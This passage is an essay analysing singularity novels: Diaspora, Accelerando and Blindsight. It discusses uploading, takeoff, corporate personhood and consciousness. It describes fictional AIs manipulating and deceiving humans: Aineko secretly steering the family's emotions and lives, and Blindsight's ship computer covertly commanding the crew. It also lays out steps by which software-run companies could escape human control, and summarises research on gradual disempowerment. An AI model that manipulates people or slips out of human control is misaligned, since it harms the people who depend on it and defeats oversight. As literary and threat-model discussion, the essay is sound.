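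After the storm, Yatima finds a bridger named Orlando crushed under his house and asks whether he wants the Introdus. He asks only for his partner, Liana, who is dead. When a wall starts to fall, Yatima uploads him without an answer, then feels as guilty as if Yatima had caused the lightning. Orlando later has a son and joins an expedition to the stars. Unlike Peer, who edited himself to be content, Orlando was not edited, so his later life is some evidence that the rescue was good for him. It doesn't show that he would have agreed to it, or that the twelve dying strangers whom Yatima and Inoshiro upload next would have.

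By 3015, famine has killed the fleshers in the last enclaves. Many citizens worked hard to save them, and nobody conquered them or wanted their land. Good and Vinge worried about what machines might do to people, but in *Diaspora* the citizens inherit the Earth mainly because software could survive a disaster that bodies couldn't.

### A thousand expeditions

Yatima moves to Carter-Zimmerman, a polis devoted to physics, whose citizens want to know why the stars collided early. The polis eventually sends a thousand copies of itself, citizens included, in all directions. *Mammoth Books Presents Wang's Carpets*, a story Egan reworked for the novel, introduces Orlando's son Paolo relaxing in a bath while he waits for the copying to begin. The book then moves between the expeditions, so the same characters make different discoveries at different stars and share them with each other.

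Suppose each of the thousand expeditions carries a copy of Paolo and has a 99 per cent chance of destruction, independently of the others. The chance of losing all thousand is about one in 23,000, so at least one Paolo will almost certainly survive. But the expected number of dead Paolos is 990, and any particular one has only a one per cent chance of surviving. The plan is safe if Paolo only cares that some copy of him survives, but horrific if he cares about being the copy that does.

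Yatima and Inoshiro had disagreed about this on their first trip to Atlanta. They travelled as copies, with their originals paused at home and set to restart if they didn't return. Yatima reasoned that if they got stuck they might as well kill themselves, since the originals would carry on. Inoshiro already felt different from the version at home and wanted to live. Twenty-one years later, in the burning city, Yatima thinks of dying there as a merciful loss of memory. That is consistent with Moravec's view that copies start as one person and gradually diverge. Little is lost if a copy dies after a few bad days, but a copy on an expedition could die after centuries of separate life.

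A large enough danger could also threaten every copy. In the story, the copies will spread through ten million cubic light years, the volume of a sphere about 270 light years across. The galaxy is hundreds of times wider. The travellers eventually learn of a coming catastrophe that they can escape only by leaving the universe.

Some readers complain that characters with backups are never in real danger. Egan answered in a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford for the magazine *Aurealis* that people who become software will obviously make backups, and that such readers should get over it. The novel's last pages suggest that something is still at stake for these characters. Yatima, very far from home, supposes that other copies have already done everything still worth doing, but decides that there are some discoveries one has to make for oneself.

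### No minds above ours in kind

*Diaspora* contains no superintelligence in Vinge's strong sense, even after nine centuries of software minds. Egan explained this to Blackford by comparing minds with computers. Once a computer can perform a few basic operations, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. His 1988 Amiga 500 could do whatever his 2008 iMac did if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that minds are similar, and that humans crossed the threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning. If so, beings a billion years older might think faster and know more, but with patience and "a very large notebook" we could understand whatever they told us.

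This answers Vinge's example of the dog that gains no human insight however fast its mind runs. Dogs are below the threshold that people have already passed, so Vinge would have to show that there is another threshold higher up, and he gave no independent reason to think so.

Egan's fiction fits the claim. At the assembly in Atlanta, a flesher woman hears the polis's explanation of why the neutron stars are falling together and says it can't be right. Although she thinks hundreds of times more slowly than the citizens, their own simulations later support her. The SF Encyclopedia describes *Incandescence* (2008) as a story of conceptual breakthrough among beings with roughly medieval technology who live close to a black hole. These examples illustrate the claim but aren't evidence for it, because Egan chose how intelligent his characters would be.

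The comparison with computers proves less than it seems to. By Moravec's estimate, a brain performs ten trillion instructions a second. A person working through them in a notebook at one a second would need more than 300,000 years to reproduce one second of thought. Even then, the person might understand none of it, just as someone can follow the rules for long division without knowing why they work. Egan must also assume that every idea breaks down into pieces small enough for a human to grasp. Mathematics offers some support for this. In the same interview, Egan remarked that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the notoriously difficult mathematics of general relativity.

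Following an idea is also very different from finding it, as one of Egan's characters demonstrates. Yatima asks the mathematician Radiya why programs can't work out every theorem. Radiya replies that ten possible moves at each step give 10²⁰ paths after twenty steps. A searcher that checked a billion paths a second would need about three thousand years. One with enough insight to rule out eight of the ten moves each time would have about a million paths left and finish in a thousandth of a second. At forty steps, the second searcher needs about eighteen minutes and the first needs far longer than the age of the universe, although both could understand the proof once they had it.

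Egan was also sceptical of recursive self-improvement. He told Blackford that it didn't obviously violate physics or logic, but that people who thought it overwhelmingly likely were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light". His threshold doesn't support this scepticism, because Good's argument requires only machines that design better machines than people do. Industrialisation transformed the world in a few generations without any change in the human brain, and large numbers of faster minds with better methods might transform it much faster. Growth models of takeoff address how quickly this could happen. In *Diaspora*, citizens are held back partly by choice, because they distrust exponential growth, and partly by their hardware, which reached its physical limits around 2750.

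When Egan compared his two computers, he made an exception for the Amiga's inability to respond to external events in real time. Conflicts, markets and disasters are external events. The physical world does slow fast thinkers down. Carter-Zimmerman's physicists, for example, spend eight centuries on a single particle accelerator. But the fleshers understood what a neutron star was and still had less than a day between the warning and the burst. A citizen could do about two years of thinking in that time.

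## Accelerando: an economy that leaves humans behind

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows one family through a singularity that takes most of the twenty-first century. *Asimov's Science Fiction* published its nine chapters as separate stories between June 2001 and December 2004, and Charles Stross then joined them into a novel. Unlike the citizens of Egan's *Diaspora*, who have little use for the Earth, the novel's software minds get their start through company law and want the planets as raw material.

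The story begins with Manfred Macx, who thinks up inventions and business schemes and gives them away. Grateful strangers supply him with hotel rooms and free travel, so he hardly needs money. Pamela, who marries and later divorces him, tries to persuade expatriate entrepreneurs to pay their US taxes. Their daughter Amber ends up ruling a small state in orbit around Jupiter. Amber's son Sirhan lives in a city that floats in Saturn's atmosphere. Manfred's robot cat, Aineko, accompanies the family throughout.

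In an Amsterdam bar, Manfred explains his long-term plan to take the planets apart and turn them into computronium, matter rearranged to do as much computation as physics allows. The pieces would form a Matrioshka brain, nested shells of computers around the sun, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Other people and machines carry out much of this plan within his lifetime. Stross tracks their progress in news bulletins, many of which appear in the LessWrong essay *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*.

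| Decade | Newcomers | State of the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| 2010s | Uploaded lobsters, companies run by software | Chip factories add as much processing power each day as human births do |
| 2030s | Children who do half their thinking outside their skulls | Machines far exceed humanity's total brainpower |
| 2050s | Self-aware corporations | Mercury is gone and Venus is a cloud of debris |
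| 2070s | Economics 2.0 | Capitalism has collapsed, and the Moon and Mars are coming apart |
| 2080s | The Vile Offspring, the resimulated dead | Earth is next, and refugees gather at Saturn |

### Agents and lobsters

Manfred does some of his thinking outside his head, using glasses that connect him to a cloud of software agents. The agents look into whatever interests him and share what they have learned while he sleeps. After six hours offline he starts to panic. In May 2026, readers on the technology forum Hacker News compared the novel's software to current AI agents. Stross, who posts there as cstross, replied that he had written the first chapter, "Lobsters", in 1998, when the direction of events was already obvious. (He gave its publication date as 2002, but the book's publication history lists June 2001.) Unlike Manfred, who owns much of his hardware and has sewn it into his jacket,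 people now mostly rent their agents from a few large companies.

In "Lobsters", a caller with a heavy Russian accent phones Manfred and asks for help to defect. Manfred takes the caller for an old espionage program and throws the phone into a canal. When the caller tries again, Manfred learns that he is talking to California spiny lobsters. A laboratory uploaded them one neuron at a time, much as in Moravec's procedure, and they have since absorbed an expert system that gives them language. They have escaped onto the internet, which bewilders them, and they aren't very bright. They want to get away from humans before the singularity.

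Manfred finds the lobsters a job. The investor Bob Franklin plans to put a self-replicating factory on a comet, but once it is a few light-minutes away, nobody on Earth could steer it in time, and a human crew would cost too much. Manfred offers him the lobsters as pilots on condition that they get an employment contract. Franklin can't buy the software and ignore the condition, because Manfred patented the idea of lobster pilots that morning and assigned the rights to a foundation.

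Franklin protests that the lobsters are only ten million neurons attached to a grammar program. Manfred answers that people will say the same about Franklin once he is uploaded, and that whatever rule they adopt for lobsters will set the precedent. He makes little attempt to prove that the lobsters are conscious. Pamela mentions that the laboratory has moved on to kittens, which it hopes to sell to the Pentagon for guiding smart bombs. She thinks destroying them hardly matters, since the software can run again elsewhere, but Manfred asks how she would like to wake up a thousand times, only to die again.

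His argument probably works because it gives Franklin a selfish reason to be generous. But it applies only to minds that resemble what Franklin might become. AIs with no human or animal ancestry later get their rights in an easier way.

### Companies that own each other

That route is the limited company. A divorce lawyer phones Manfred about a company he thinks Manfred directs. Manfred tells him that the company's president, secretary and chair are all other companies, which also own its shares, and that its regulations are written in the programming language Python.

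There are more than sixteen thousand companies like it. Each has three directors and is a director of three others. The directors send instructions, which can include orders to pass on further instructions, so the network behaves like a cellular automaton. Manfred built it to do the work of a central planning office. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) explains that Manfred designed it with the Italian Communist Party in mind, as a planned economy that could still trade with the markets around it. Then somebody automates lawsuits in the same way. The suits arrive against Manfred's companies at a rate of one every sixteen seconds, or 5,400 a day, and he calculates that within a week they would occupy every court in the United States.

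The tax authorities have a similar problem with the divisions of a broken-up Microsoft. The divisions create and sell subsidiaries so quickly that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company that owed it no longer exists, although the same people are working at the same desks.

Stross never sets out in one place how companies escape from their owners, but the steps can be pieced together:

1. The law already treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and sue.
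2. Software can do everything the law requires of a company, such as filing accounts and electing directors.
3. People give AIs companies of their own, because this makes each AI a legal person.
4. Companies can own one another in a circle, so the chain of ownership need not end with a human being.
5. The quickest and most ruthless companies take over the rest, and eventually some of them become conscious.

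A financial instrument, a "self-propelled options web", owns eleven-year-old Amber until she has worked off her debt in orbit around Jupiter. Stross remarks that this isn't exactly slavery. The arrangement, which includes Manfred's shell companies, keeps her out of her mother's reach.

The fourth step may be harder to prevent than it looks, even while humans still write the laws. British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director, but a director who signs whatever the software recommends would satisfy the rule without controlling anything. The refugees on Saturn eventually ban the formation of limited liability companies altogether. The leaflet that lists their laws explains the ban only with a cross-reference to "singularity".

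### Economics 2.0

Economics 2.0 is a set of algorithms that allocate resources better than human markets do. By the 2070s it has displaced capitalism in the inner solar system. Sirhan explains to Amber's crew why the people who uploaded in the hope of getting rich were disappointed. An upload could copy itself onto any spare computer, so the supply of skilled workers became unlimited and the price of their work kept falling. Sirhan says that humans can't retrain for this economy either, because its money measures originality, meaning whatever lets one mind outmanoeuvre another, and humans evolved to be conservative.

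The remaining option is what the Saturn leaflet calls "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". A person can add extensions fast and flexible enough to compete, but these replace the person's continuous train of thought with a record of bids and requests passing between separate software agents. According to Sirhan, the result is very efficient but isn't a conscious human being in any recognisable sense.

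Humans would be too slow to take part in Economics 2.0, because prices would change long before they finished reading them. This would be true even if a patient human with a large enough notebook could understand the system, as Egan would presumably argue.

It is less obvious why people would need to take part in Economics 2.0. The Saturn colony still uses ordinary money, which the leaflet calls Economics 1.0, and is richer than any earlier human society. Food, housing and even monster trucks are free, so people can survive without being employable. The greater danger is that humans rely on matter and sunlight that faster minds could use, and cannot defend their claim to them. The leaflet warns that signing a contract with anyone running Economics 2.0 is legal but stupid.

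A human who owned a tiny share of an economy that grew a billionfold would have a fortune, but only for as long as the new minds chose to honour that share. Sirhan says only that knowing how to invest in Economics 2.0 is beyond an unaugmented human, but plenty of investors today hold index funds without understanding the companies in them.

While Amber was away on a starship, another copy of her stayed at home and went bankrupt. Bailiffs, which are limited companies that have learned to imitate people, come to Saturn to collect what they think she is hiding. They give the city five thousand seconds, or about 83 minutes, to surrender everything. They also send a video of a pilot who sounds drunk. Sirhan attributes this to a brain disease, a common side effect of shoddy treatments for working in Economics 2.0. The pilot is fake, because the ship has just braked at ninety times Earth's gravity,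 which would have crushed him.

Whether Economics 2.0 is still capitalism depends on which features one counts. Stross's bulletin announces that capitalism has collapsed, and algorithms that allocate resources directly sound more like Manfred's planning office than a market. But Economics 2.0 keeps money, debts, takeovers and repossession, so it can also be read as perfected capitalism without human beings. This reading fits the plot better, because the characters are in danger from creditors, and a planned economy would not need to enforce debts. In *The Technological Singularity*, Stephens (2015) interprets the singularity in general along these lines, as a projection of late capitalism in which the financial derivative becomes a posthuman agent. Marszalski calls the novel dystopian, arguing that an economy is supposed to supply what people need.

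### The Vile Offspring

Pamela calls the posthumans "Vile Offspring", where Moravec and the Extropians had called them "mind children". She compares their treatment of people to ethnic cleansing, in which the perpetrators first crowd people they consider worthless into a place with few resources, then decide that they aren't worth even those resources.

By the 2080s, the Offspring's shells of computers have dimmed the sunlight so much that plants on Earth are starving, and the planet is due to be taken apart. The latest generation is less hostile than its predecessors but harder to understand. Stross compares humans to tapeworms, which have about a thousand neurons and do not know what their host is thinking.

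Accelerando has plenty of violence, but no single battle or coup decides the outcome. Most of the early steps toward it help somebody. The lobsters get a job, Amber escapes from her mother, and dying people get another life as uploads.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how a similar process could happen in reality. Economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition pushes firms and states to use it, and their reasons for looking after people weaken even if no AI rebels. People who have lost economic influence then find it harder to defend their political influence.

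The paper does not appear to cite *Accelerando*, but Pamela makes part of its argument in the novel's first chapter, when she tells Manfred that his gifts to foreign companies are destroying the tax base that pays for pensions. The paper's version is more plausible because it requires neither uploads nor conscious corporations, only ordinary organisations that replace people one task at a time. Stross, however, works out a legal form in which machines could hold property after their owners were no longer involved.

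### The novel's figures

Stross measures thinking power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In his version of the 2010s, women give birth to 45,000 babies a day, whose brains together represent 10²³ MIPS. (The real number of births is about eight times higher.) That is about 2 × 10¹⁸ MIPS per brain. Moravec estimated 10⁷ MIPS in *Mind Children* and later raised this to 10⁸, so Stross's figure is about twenty billion times Moravec's later estimate.

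A slip in the units probably explains much of the gap. In the first chapter, a chip that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second has about a tenth of the minimum power of a brain. Three years later, factories make thirty million chips a day, which also add up to 10²³ MIPS, so each chip would have to be some 300,000 times as fast as the earlier ones. If 10²³ were instead a count of single instructions, each chip would perform about 3 × 10¹⁵ a second and each brain about 2 × 10¹⁸, and both figures would be roughly in line with those in the first chapter.

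In the 2030s, the processors around humanity reach 10³³ MIPS and double in number every twenty million seconds, or about seven and a half months. By the end of the fifth chapter, the total is 10⁴² MIPS.

- 10⁴² is a billion times 10³³.
- A billion is about 2³⁰, so this growth takes 30 doublings.
- At twenty million seconds each, they take 600 million seconds, or 19 years.

Growth from the early 2030s to the early 2050s roughly matches the dates in the story. The Blight's doubling time, by contrast, shrinks from an hour to a second. A commenter on the LessWrong essay attributes this difference to how superintelligence arises. In Vinge's novel it arrives when somebody runs the right program, while in Stross's it arrives when there are enough computers. *Accelerando* therefore depends more on factories that build factories than on Good's argument about machines that redesign themselves.

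Landauer's principle provides another check. A computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit of information it erases, and the minimum is smaller at lower temperatures. Amber says the outer shells of a Matrioshka brain are as cold as liquid nitrogen. At that temperature, the sun's entire output would be enough for about 5 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. But 10⁴² MIPS is 10⁴⁸ instructions a second, and an ordinary instruction erases many bits. The novel's computers would therefore have to be reversible, or designed to avoid erasing information. If Stross's figures really are a million times too high, the computers wouldn't need to be reversible.

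### Why nobody has visited

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, if civilisations are common in the galaxy, none has visited us. Stross's answer is that advanced minds don't travel. Amber and her crew reach this conclusion after they travel as uploads, in a starship the size of a drink can, to an alien communications router orbiting a dim star three light years away. The router sends them on to an old Matrioshka brain whose builders have vanished. Its main inhabitants are companies, which breed, trade and use captured minds as currency. Amber buys her freedom by selling them what she presents as a human civilisation. It is actually a simulated Iranian city where alien scavengers have taken over the bodies of background characters that lack consciousness.

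The explanation depends on latency, the time a signal takes to arrive, and bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry. The alien brain is half a light-hour across. To a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, a message crossing that brain would seem to take 57 years, and a round trip of six light years would seem to take six million years. Such a mind might also be too large to transmit over any affordable link, and travellers would come home to an economy that had replaced itself many times over. So these minds all stay near the centre. Eventually competition among them produces something like Economics 2.0, which consumes its creators and then slowly runs down.

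The delays are real physics, but the conclusion requires every civilisation to respond to them in the same way. The LessWrong essay objects that one self-replicating probe would be enough to fill the galaxy, and asks why nobody would rather rule an empty solar system than be poor in a crowded one. A commenter adds that even short-sighted traders could profit from distant stars, because they could resell their claims moments after buying them instead of waiting for the probe to arrive. This trade would collapse if a new economy refused to recognise the old one's contracts, which seems likely in this novel, but pioneers who wanted a solar system to themselves wouldn't need the contracts.

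Stross's own ending supports them. Humans settle around another dim star using wormholes they tore out of the alien routers, and they can tolerate the distances because they think slowly. Latency may explain why the fastest minds stay at home, but slower minds from the same civilisations could still have spread.

### The resimulated dead

In the 2080s, reconstructions of historical figures begin to arrive at Saturn. They read in a leaflet that their memories of dying are false and that they have never been alive before. The Vile Offspring reconstructed them from their documented works and the genes of their relatives' descendants, simulated their lives, and then discarded them. Nobody knows why, but the leaflet lists possible motives, including the study of history, entertainment, revenge and economic forgery.

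The newcomers can't claim their originals' property and have no automatic right to their originals' identities. They should ask for citizenship quickly, because being able to ask is one of the legal tests of sapience. Anyone who suspects they are a fictional character must contact the city immediately.

Simmons's TechnoCore made its Keats in a similar way, from poems and biographical records. Such records contain far too little information to recover a particular mind. A prolific author's complete works come to perhaps half a billion bits and a human genome to about six billion. A brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so even at one bit per synapse, the works and genome together would supply less than a ten-thousandth of the information needed. Many different minds could have written the same books, so the leaflet is right to treat each arrival as a new person. Stross later compared the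 arrivals to AI slop, produced in such quantities that they amount to an attack on the surviving humans.

### Aineko

Aineko begins as a Sony toy cat. Manfred keeps upgrading it, Pamela secretly modifies it, and by the 2080s it is far more intelligent than any of its owners. It keeps its cat body because humans underestimate small, furry animals.

Long after the family has fled the solar system, a message arrives, supposedly from another copy of Manfred far away in the router network. It may be an attack, so Aineko asks Manfred for permission to run a fresh copy of him alongside the message in a sealed simulation. The copy would give a single yes or no about whether to trust the message, and Aineko would then destroy both the simulation and the copy. Manfred asks whether the copy could be spared. Aineko refuses, because a copy that expected rescue after a yes would have a reason to lie, and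 because anything that came out with him could carry the attack. Vinge's High Lab researchers took no such care. Aineko's precaution could still fail, however, if the message persuaded the copy to answer yes.

During the negotiation, Aineko admits that it broke up Manfred's marriage because he had better ideas when he was unhappy. It has been breeding the family for generations as a hobby. It says their memories are accurate but that it manipulated the feelings attached to them. None of them can check this, because Aineko understands their minds better than they do. Then Manni, a young clone of Manfred whom Sirhan is raising, kills the cat's body. Manfred suspects that Aineko provoked the attack so that the family would feel the matter was closed.

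Stross neatly solves the problem of writing a mind cleverer than his own. As the novelist, he already knows what every character is going to do, and he lets the cat, Aineko, know it too. The drawback is that nothing could count against Aineko's cleverness, because Stross can say the cat planned whatever the family does.

### Whether anybody survives

In the last chapter, people are raising children in habitats joined by wormholes, and Manfred and Pamela are reconciled. The LessWrong essay takes this ending more or less at face value. Its author wanted a worked-out example of a future in which many powers compete and no single AI ever takes control, and thinks *Accelerando* is about as optimistic as such a future could plausibly be, but doubts that humans would really do so well.

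Stross replied under the essay that the book is much less optimistic than that. By his account, Aineko is the narrator, most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and the survivors in the ninth are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. In the Hacker News discussion of May 2026, Stross, posting as cstross, repeated that humanity is extinct by the end and lives on only in the memory of "something arguably not alive". He no longer expects a singularity of any kind in the real world.

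Some of the text supports him. The narrator of the last chapter calls the human settlement an "infestation" and gives our lifespan as two to three billion seconds, which is an odd way for a human to talk. Aineko admits to having carried Pamela around in its head, and she remembers nothing between leaving Saturn and finding herself with Manfred. But Aineko also complains that it can't break into the archive where the original Manfred is stored, which would be strange if it had made the world itself, though it could be lying about that too. The essayist, who had read the book before, had either missed the idea or forgotten it, and a reader who never saw Stross's comments could easily finish the novel believing that the family got away.

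## Blindsight: intelligence without consciousness

In *Accelerando*, the economy of the Vile Offspring favours minds that have given up consciousness. In *Blindsight* (2006), Peter Watts, a Canadian novelist with a doctorate in marine biology, imagines aliens that never had consciousness and can still out-think people. He ended the book with notes and more than a hundred scientific references.

Late in the twenty-first century, a swarm of alien probes burns up over Earth. The spaceship Theseus goes looking for whoever sent them and finds Rorschach, an object almost thirty kilometres across that is still growing. It orbits a dark gas giant half a light year from Earth. Susan James, the ship's linguist, shares her brain with three other personalities. The commander, Jukka Sarasti, is a vampire, a member of an extinct, predatory human subspecies that geneticists brought back because vampires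 are cleverer than people. The ship's computer, called the Captain, normally speaks only to him. The narrator, Siri Keeton, lost half his brain to surgery as a child.

### How Rorschach fails the linguist's tests

Rorschach greets the ship in fluent English, which it has picked up by listening to radio traffic between human ships. It keeps warning the crew to stay away, but in four hours of conversation it gives no straight answer to anything else. James begins to suspect that it doesn't know what it is saying, and she and her other personalities try several tests:

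- James asks how it would respond to the prospect of a lethal environment. She is looking for signs of emotion, but it takes no longer to reply than usual.
- Sascha, one of the other personalities, sends a remark about lying cousins that contains three ambiguities. Rorschach asks to hear more about the family tree, but not what the remark means.
- She says that her nephews are "hard as Hobblinites", a word that doesn't exist. Rorschach observes that she hasn't mentioned her father.
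- She replies with an obscene insult. When contact resumes, Rorschach is as friendly as before.

James concludes that Rorschach knows the rules of human language without understanding any of it. She adds that it may still be intelligent in other ways.

The crew then send a probe and stop answering Rorschach's calls. Its messages turn abusive. Then it announces that some consultant must have told them nobody is there, and that they take it for a Chinese Room. It says that they will all die, James first. The crew decide that its rules have merely produced a threat, using the only name it had heard. This seems too quick, since guessing a stranger's private theory from their silence is much harder than noticing a made-up word. Even if they are right, they are no safer, because Rorschach later cripples the ship.

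### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe and passes them back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Searle argued that a computer running a program only does what the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

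Classics of Science Fiction's *Blindsight by Peter Watts* (2026), a review of the novel, treats Searle's Chinese room argument as the novel's main basis and says Searle was arguing against the idea that a computer with every human ability would be conscious. But Searle's 1980 paper was mainly about whether a system understands the symbols it uses. Someone could accept that a machine understands Chinese and still doubt that it feels anything.

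Siri, who calls himself a Chinese Room, thinks Searle's argument is a fallacy. He says that the man is only one component, like a single neuron, and that the whole room understands. Searle had already answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of Siri's view can say that a second mind would then be running in the man's head without his knowledge. This is less strange in the novel than elsewhere, because James has four minds in one head.

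Rorschach is a poor example of a Chinese Room. Searle assumed that his room's rules were perfect, so the room would ask what a Hobblinite is, just as a Chinese speaker would ask about a nonsense word in Chinese. James's tests can show that a conversation is bad, but no test of this kind could settle Searle's claim that even a flawless conversation wouldn't show understanding.

### What the captured scramblers can do

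Creatures called scramblers live inside Rorschach. They have many jointed arms, like brittle stars, but no genes and no brain. They think with their sensory and motor nerves whenever those nerves are otherwise idle. Robert Cunningham, the ship's biologist, thinks Rorschach's magnetic fields run much of the scramblers' metabolism, so he compares scramblers to honeycomb and Rorschach to the bees.

One young scrambler hides from the crew by moving only while their eyes jump from one point to another, when human vision briefly cuts out. To do this, it must detect the firing of their nerves from across a room. The trick fails in front of several people because their eyes don't all jump at the same time.

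The crew capture two scramblers, and James discovers them exchanging rapid clicks through the wall between their cells. She tries to decode the language by torture but never works it out. One scrambler sees a shape, the other has a menu of shapes, and microwaves hurt both until the second picks the shape the first saw. They can succeed only by communicating, so James knows what each message must have contained. In six and a half minutes they progress from yellow squares to shifting four-dimensional solids. Ten minutes after she shows them that one plus one equals two, they predict ten-digit prime numbers.

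These results show intelligence, but as Cunningham points out, plenty of computer programs can calculate without being conscious. The case against consciousness rests mainly on two other experiments.

In one scene, James shows a captive scrambler named Stretch pictures of a pyramid, a star, a scrambler and Rorschach, and asks it to name them. Stretch leaves out the scrambler until the crew turns on the microwaves. Siri later decides that Stretch had listed the things it was aware of, which didn't include itself. But this was one mistake by a dying animal, in a simple code James had only just invented, and conscious people also sometimes forget to include themselves when they count the guests at a table.

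In the second, Sarasti lets oxygen, which is poisonous to scramblers, into their cells while they solve puzzles, and their performance doesn't change. He then stabs Siri through the hand, and the pain distracts Siri so much that he misses an armed robot behind him. Sarasti argues that awareness of one threat keeps a conscious animal from noticing others. However, the scramblers may be unable to sense oxygen, just as a person can breathe a fatal dose of carbon monoxide without noticing because the body has no good way to detect it.

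Sarasti's conclusion would also excuse what the crew have done, since nobody can torture a creature that feels nothing. James has the most to gain from believing it because she ran the experiments, but she is the last of them to accept it.

### Why speech looks like an attack

If scramblers have no inner life, most human conversation would be useless to them. Sascha asks Siri to imagine how they would interpret it, and the reasoning goes like this:

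1. A scrambler picks up a signal that is too orderly to have arisen by chance.
2. Signals from kin and allies carry useful information. Signals from enemies may also be worth decoding, for tactical reasons.
3. The scrambler decodes this one and finds people talking about how much they enjoyed an evening, or how to appreciate a work of art. None of it helps anyone survive.
4. Something intelligent has therefore produced nonsense in the form of a useful message, and decoding it has wasted the scrambler's resources.
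5. Kin and allies wouldn't do that, so the signal is an attack, and the scrambler can tell where it is coming from.

By this reasoning, humans attacked first just by broadcasting, and a peaceful greeting would make matters worse. The idea is original, though a spam filter similarly classes messages as hostile because they waste the recipient's time, without having any feelings about the sender.

The fourth step is the weakest because it ignores the possibility that the signal was meant for someone else. The third is also doubtful. A person who says they enjoyed an evening gives a listener some evidence of what they will do next weekend. Creatures that can predict human eye movements should find such information useful, even if they have never enjoyed anything. James still hopes Sarasti is wrong, because if he is right, communication could not bring peace.

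### Siri, the vampire and the ship

Siri's job is to explain the work of brilliant specialists to people on Earth without understanding it himself. He reads emotions from people's posture and pauses, and chooses his replies by rules he has worked out from observation. When his former girlfriend Chelsea is dying, he searches millions of records of other people's last conversations for something to say. He never answers her calls, because he "couldn't find an algorithm that fit".

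Unlike the scramblers, Siri feels shame and loneliness, and by the end he treasures a rambling letter from his father. But like them, he can work things out without being conscious of it. Before anyone has seen a scrambler, he keeps glimpsing bony, jointed limbs around the ship. Cunningham explains that part of Siri's brain had deduced the creatures' shape from Rorschach's structure, and that this knowledge could reach his awareness only as hallucinations.

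Siri eventually guesses that vampires are conscious only in a dreamlike way and were losing even that as they evolved. Sarasti argues against consciousness and, in the novel's terms, shows how well a mind can do with less of it. Yet Sarasti attacks Siri partly to break down his detachment, so that Siri will believe what he has learned and can persuade people on Earth. Sarasti says a drone could carry the data home but couldn't convince anyone, so even he needs a conscious mind to deal with other conscious minds.

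Near the end, a robot drives a spike into Sarasti's skull during a seizure, and the Captain uses his corpse to type messages. Siri asks whether Sarasti ever decided anything for himself. The Captain replies only that people dislike taking orders from machines and were happier this way. The crew may have been obeying the computer all along, and they have no idea whether it is conscious. Siri, the only survivor, escapes in a shuttle. During the long journey home, he hears less and less human speech on the radio, and the music stops. He suspects that the vampires have taken over.

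### Three claims of different strength

The novel's argument combines three claims that need separate evidence. The weakest is that intelligence can exist without consciousness. A stronger one is that consciousness has large drawbacks and few benefits. The strongest is that evolution will therefore remove it. Watts presented the whole book as a thought experiment. In the notes, he wrote that people who think the benefits of consciousness must outweigh its drawbacks are probably right, and that he hopes they are.

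*Blindsight* usually treats two meanings of "consciousness" as one. The first is experience, such as the way pain feels, and the second is self-awareness, or having a representation of oneself and one's own thoughts. Evidence about either can therefore seem to support a conclusion about both. Yatima's birth in *Diaspora* shows how software might acquire self-awareness, but leaves the question of experience open.

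### Whether intelligence needs consciousness

The title refers to a real condition. Some patients with damage to the brain's main visual area say they see nothing in part of their field of vision. If an experimenter asks them to guess where a light is or which way a line slopes, many do much better than chance. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a patient with no conscious sight at all who walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything.

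Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Blackmore, in *State of the Art*, finds it easy to think of a blindsight patient as a partial zombie, but warns that the idea gets harder with more thought. The patients usually have to be pushed into guessing, and their guesses are far cruder than normal sight. In 2021 the philosopher Ian Phillips argued that they do have conscious vision, but that it is so faint and degraded that they hesitate to call it seeing. That would mean blindsight isn't perception without consciousness. Even if he is wrong, and the patients do process some visual information without experiencing it, they have also lost most of the usefulness of sight.

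In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant objected that the novel's premise is "importantly and dangerously wrong". They argued that the simplest methods for general intelligence learn and reason about everything, so a system that could think about everything except itself would be harder to build than one without that gap. A second participant replied that the aliens lacked only conscious experience and could think about themselves perfectly well. A third disagreed, recalling the naming test.

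The text supports the third reader, since Sascha describes a mind whose circuitry nothing else monitors. But her description doesn't fit what the scramblers do. A creature that hides between the movements of somebody's eyes has to track where its own body is and what the observer can see of it. It must therefore represent itself in some way, so the first objection is a good one against scramblers as Watts describes them, although it doesn't show that they would feel anything.

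Experience might still come with the abilities it seems to accompany. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including memory, planning and speech. An animal that invented a new way of hiding by combining what it sensed with what it remembered would probably meet that condition. On this theory, scramblers are conscious and the crew have misread them. Researchers haven't settled whether the theory is correct, but the possibility means that intelligent behaviour without any sign of an inner life isn't enough to establish the first claim. That claim is well supported for many separate tasks but unproven for a mind that can do nearly everything.

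### What consciousness costs

Sarasti tells Siri that by the time a person decides to move a finger, the signal is already halfway down the arm. The claim comes from experiments that the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Volunteers moved a hand whenever they liked and used a fast clock to note when they first felt the urge. Electrical activity in their brains began to build about half a second before the movement, but they reported feeling the urge only about a fifth of a second before it.

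Even on Libet's figures, Sarasti is exaggerating. A signal takes roughly two hundredths of a second to travel from the brain to the hand, so it wouldn't yet have left the brain when the volunteers felt the urge. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered another explanation for the early activity. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person with no reason to move at any particular moment may move when that activity crosses a threshold. If researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them, they will see a slow rise, even though the brain hadn't decided anything when the rise began. Watts acknowledges in his notes that other researchers disputed Libet's conclusion.

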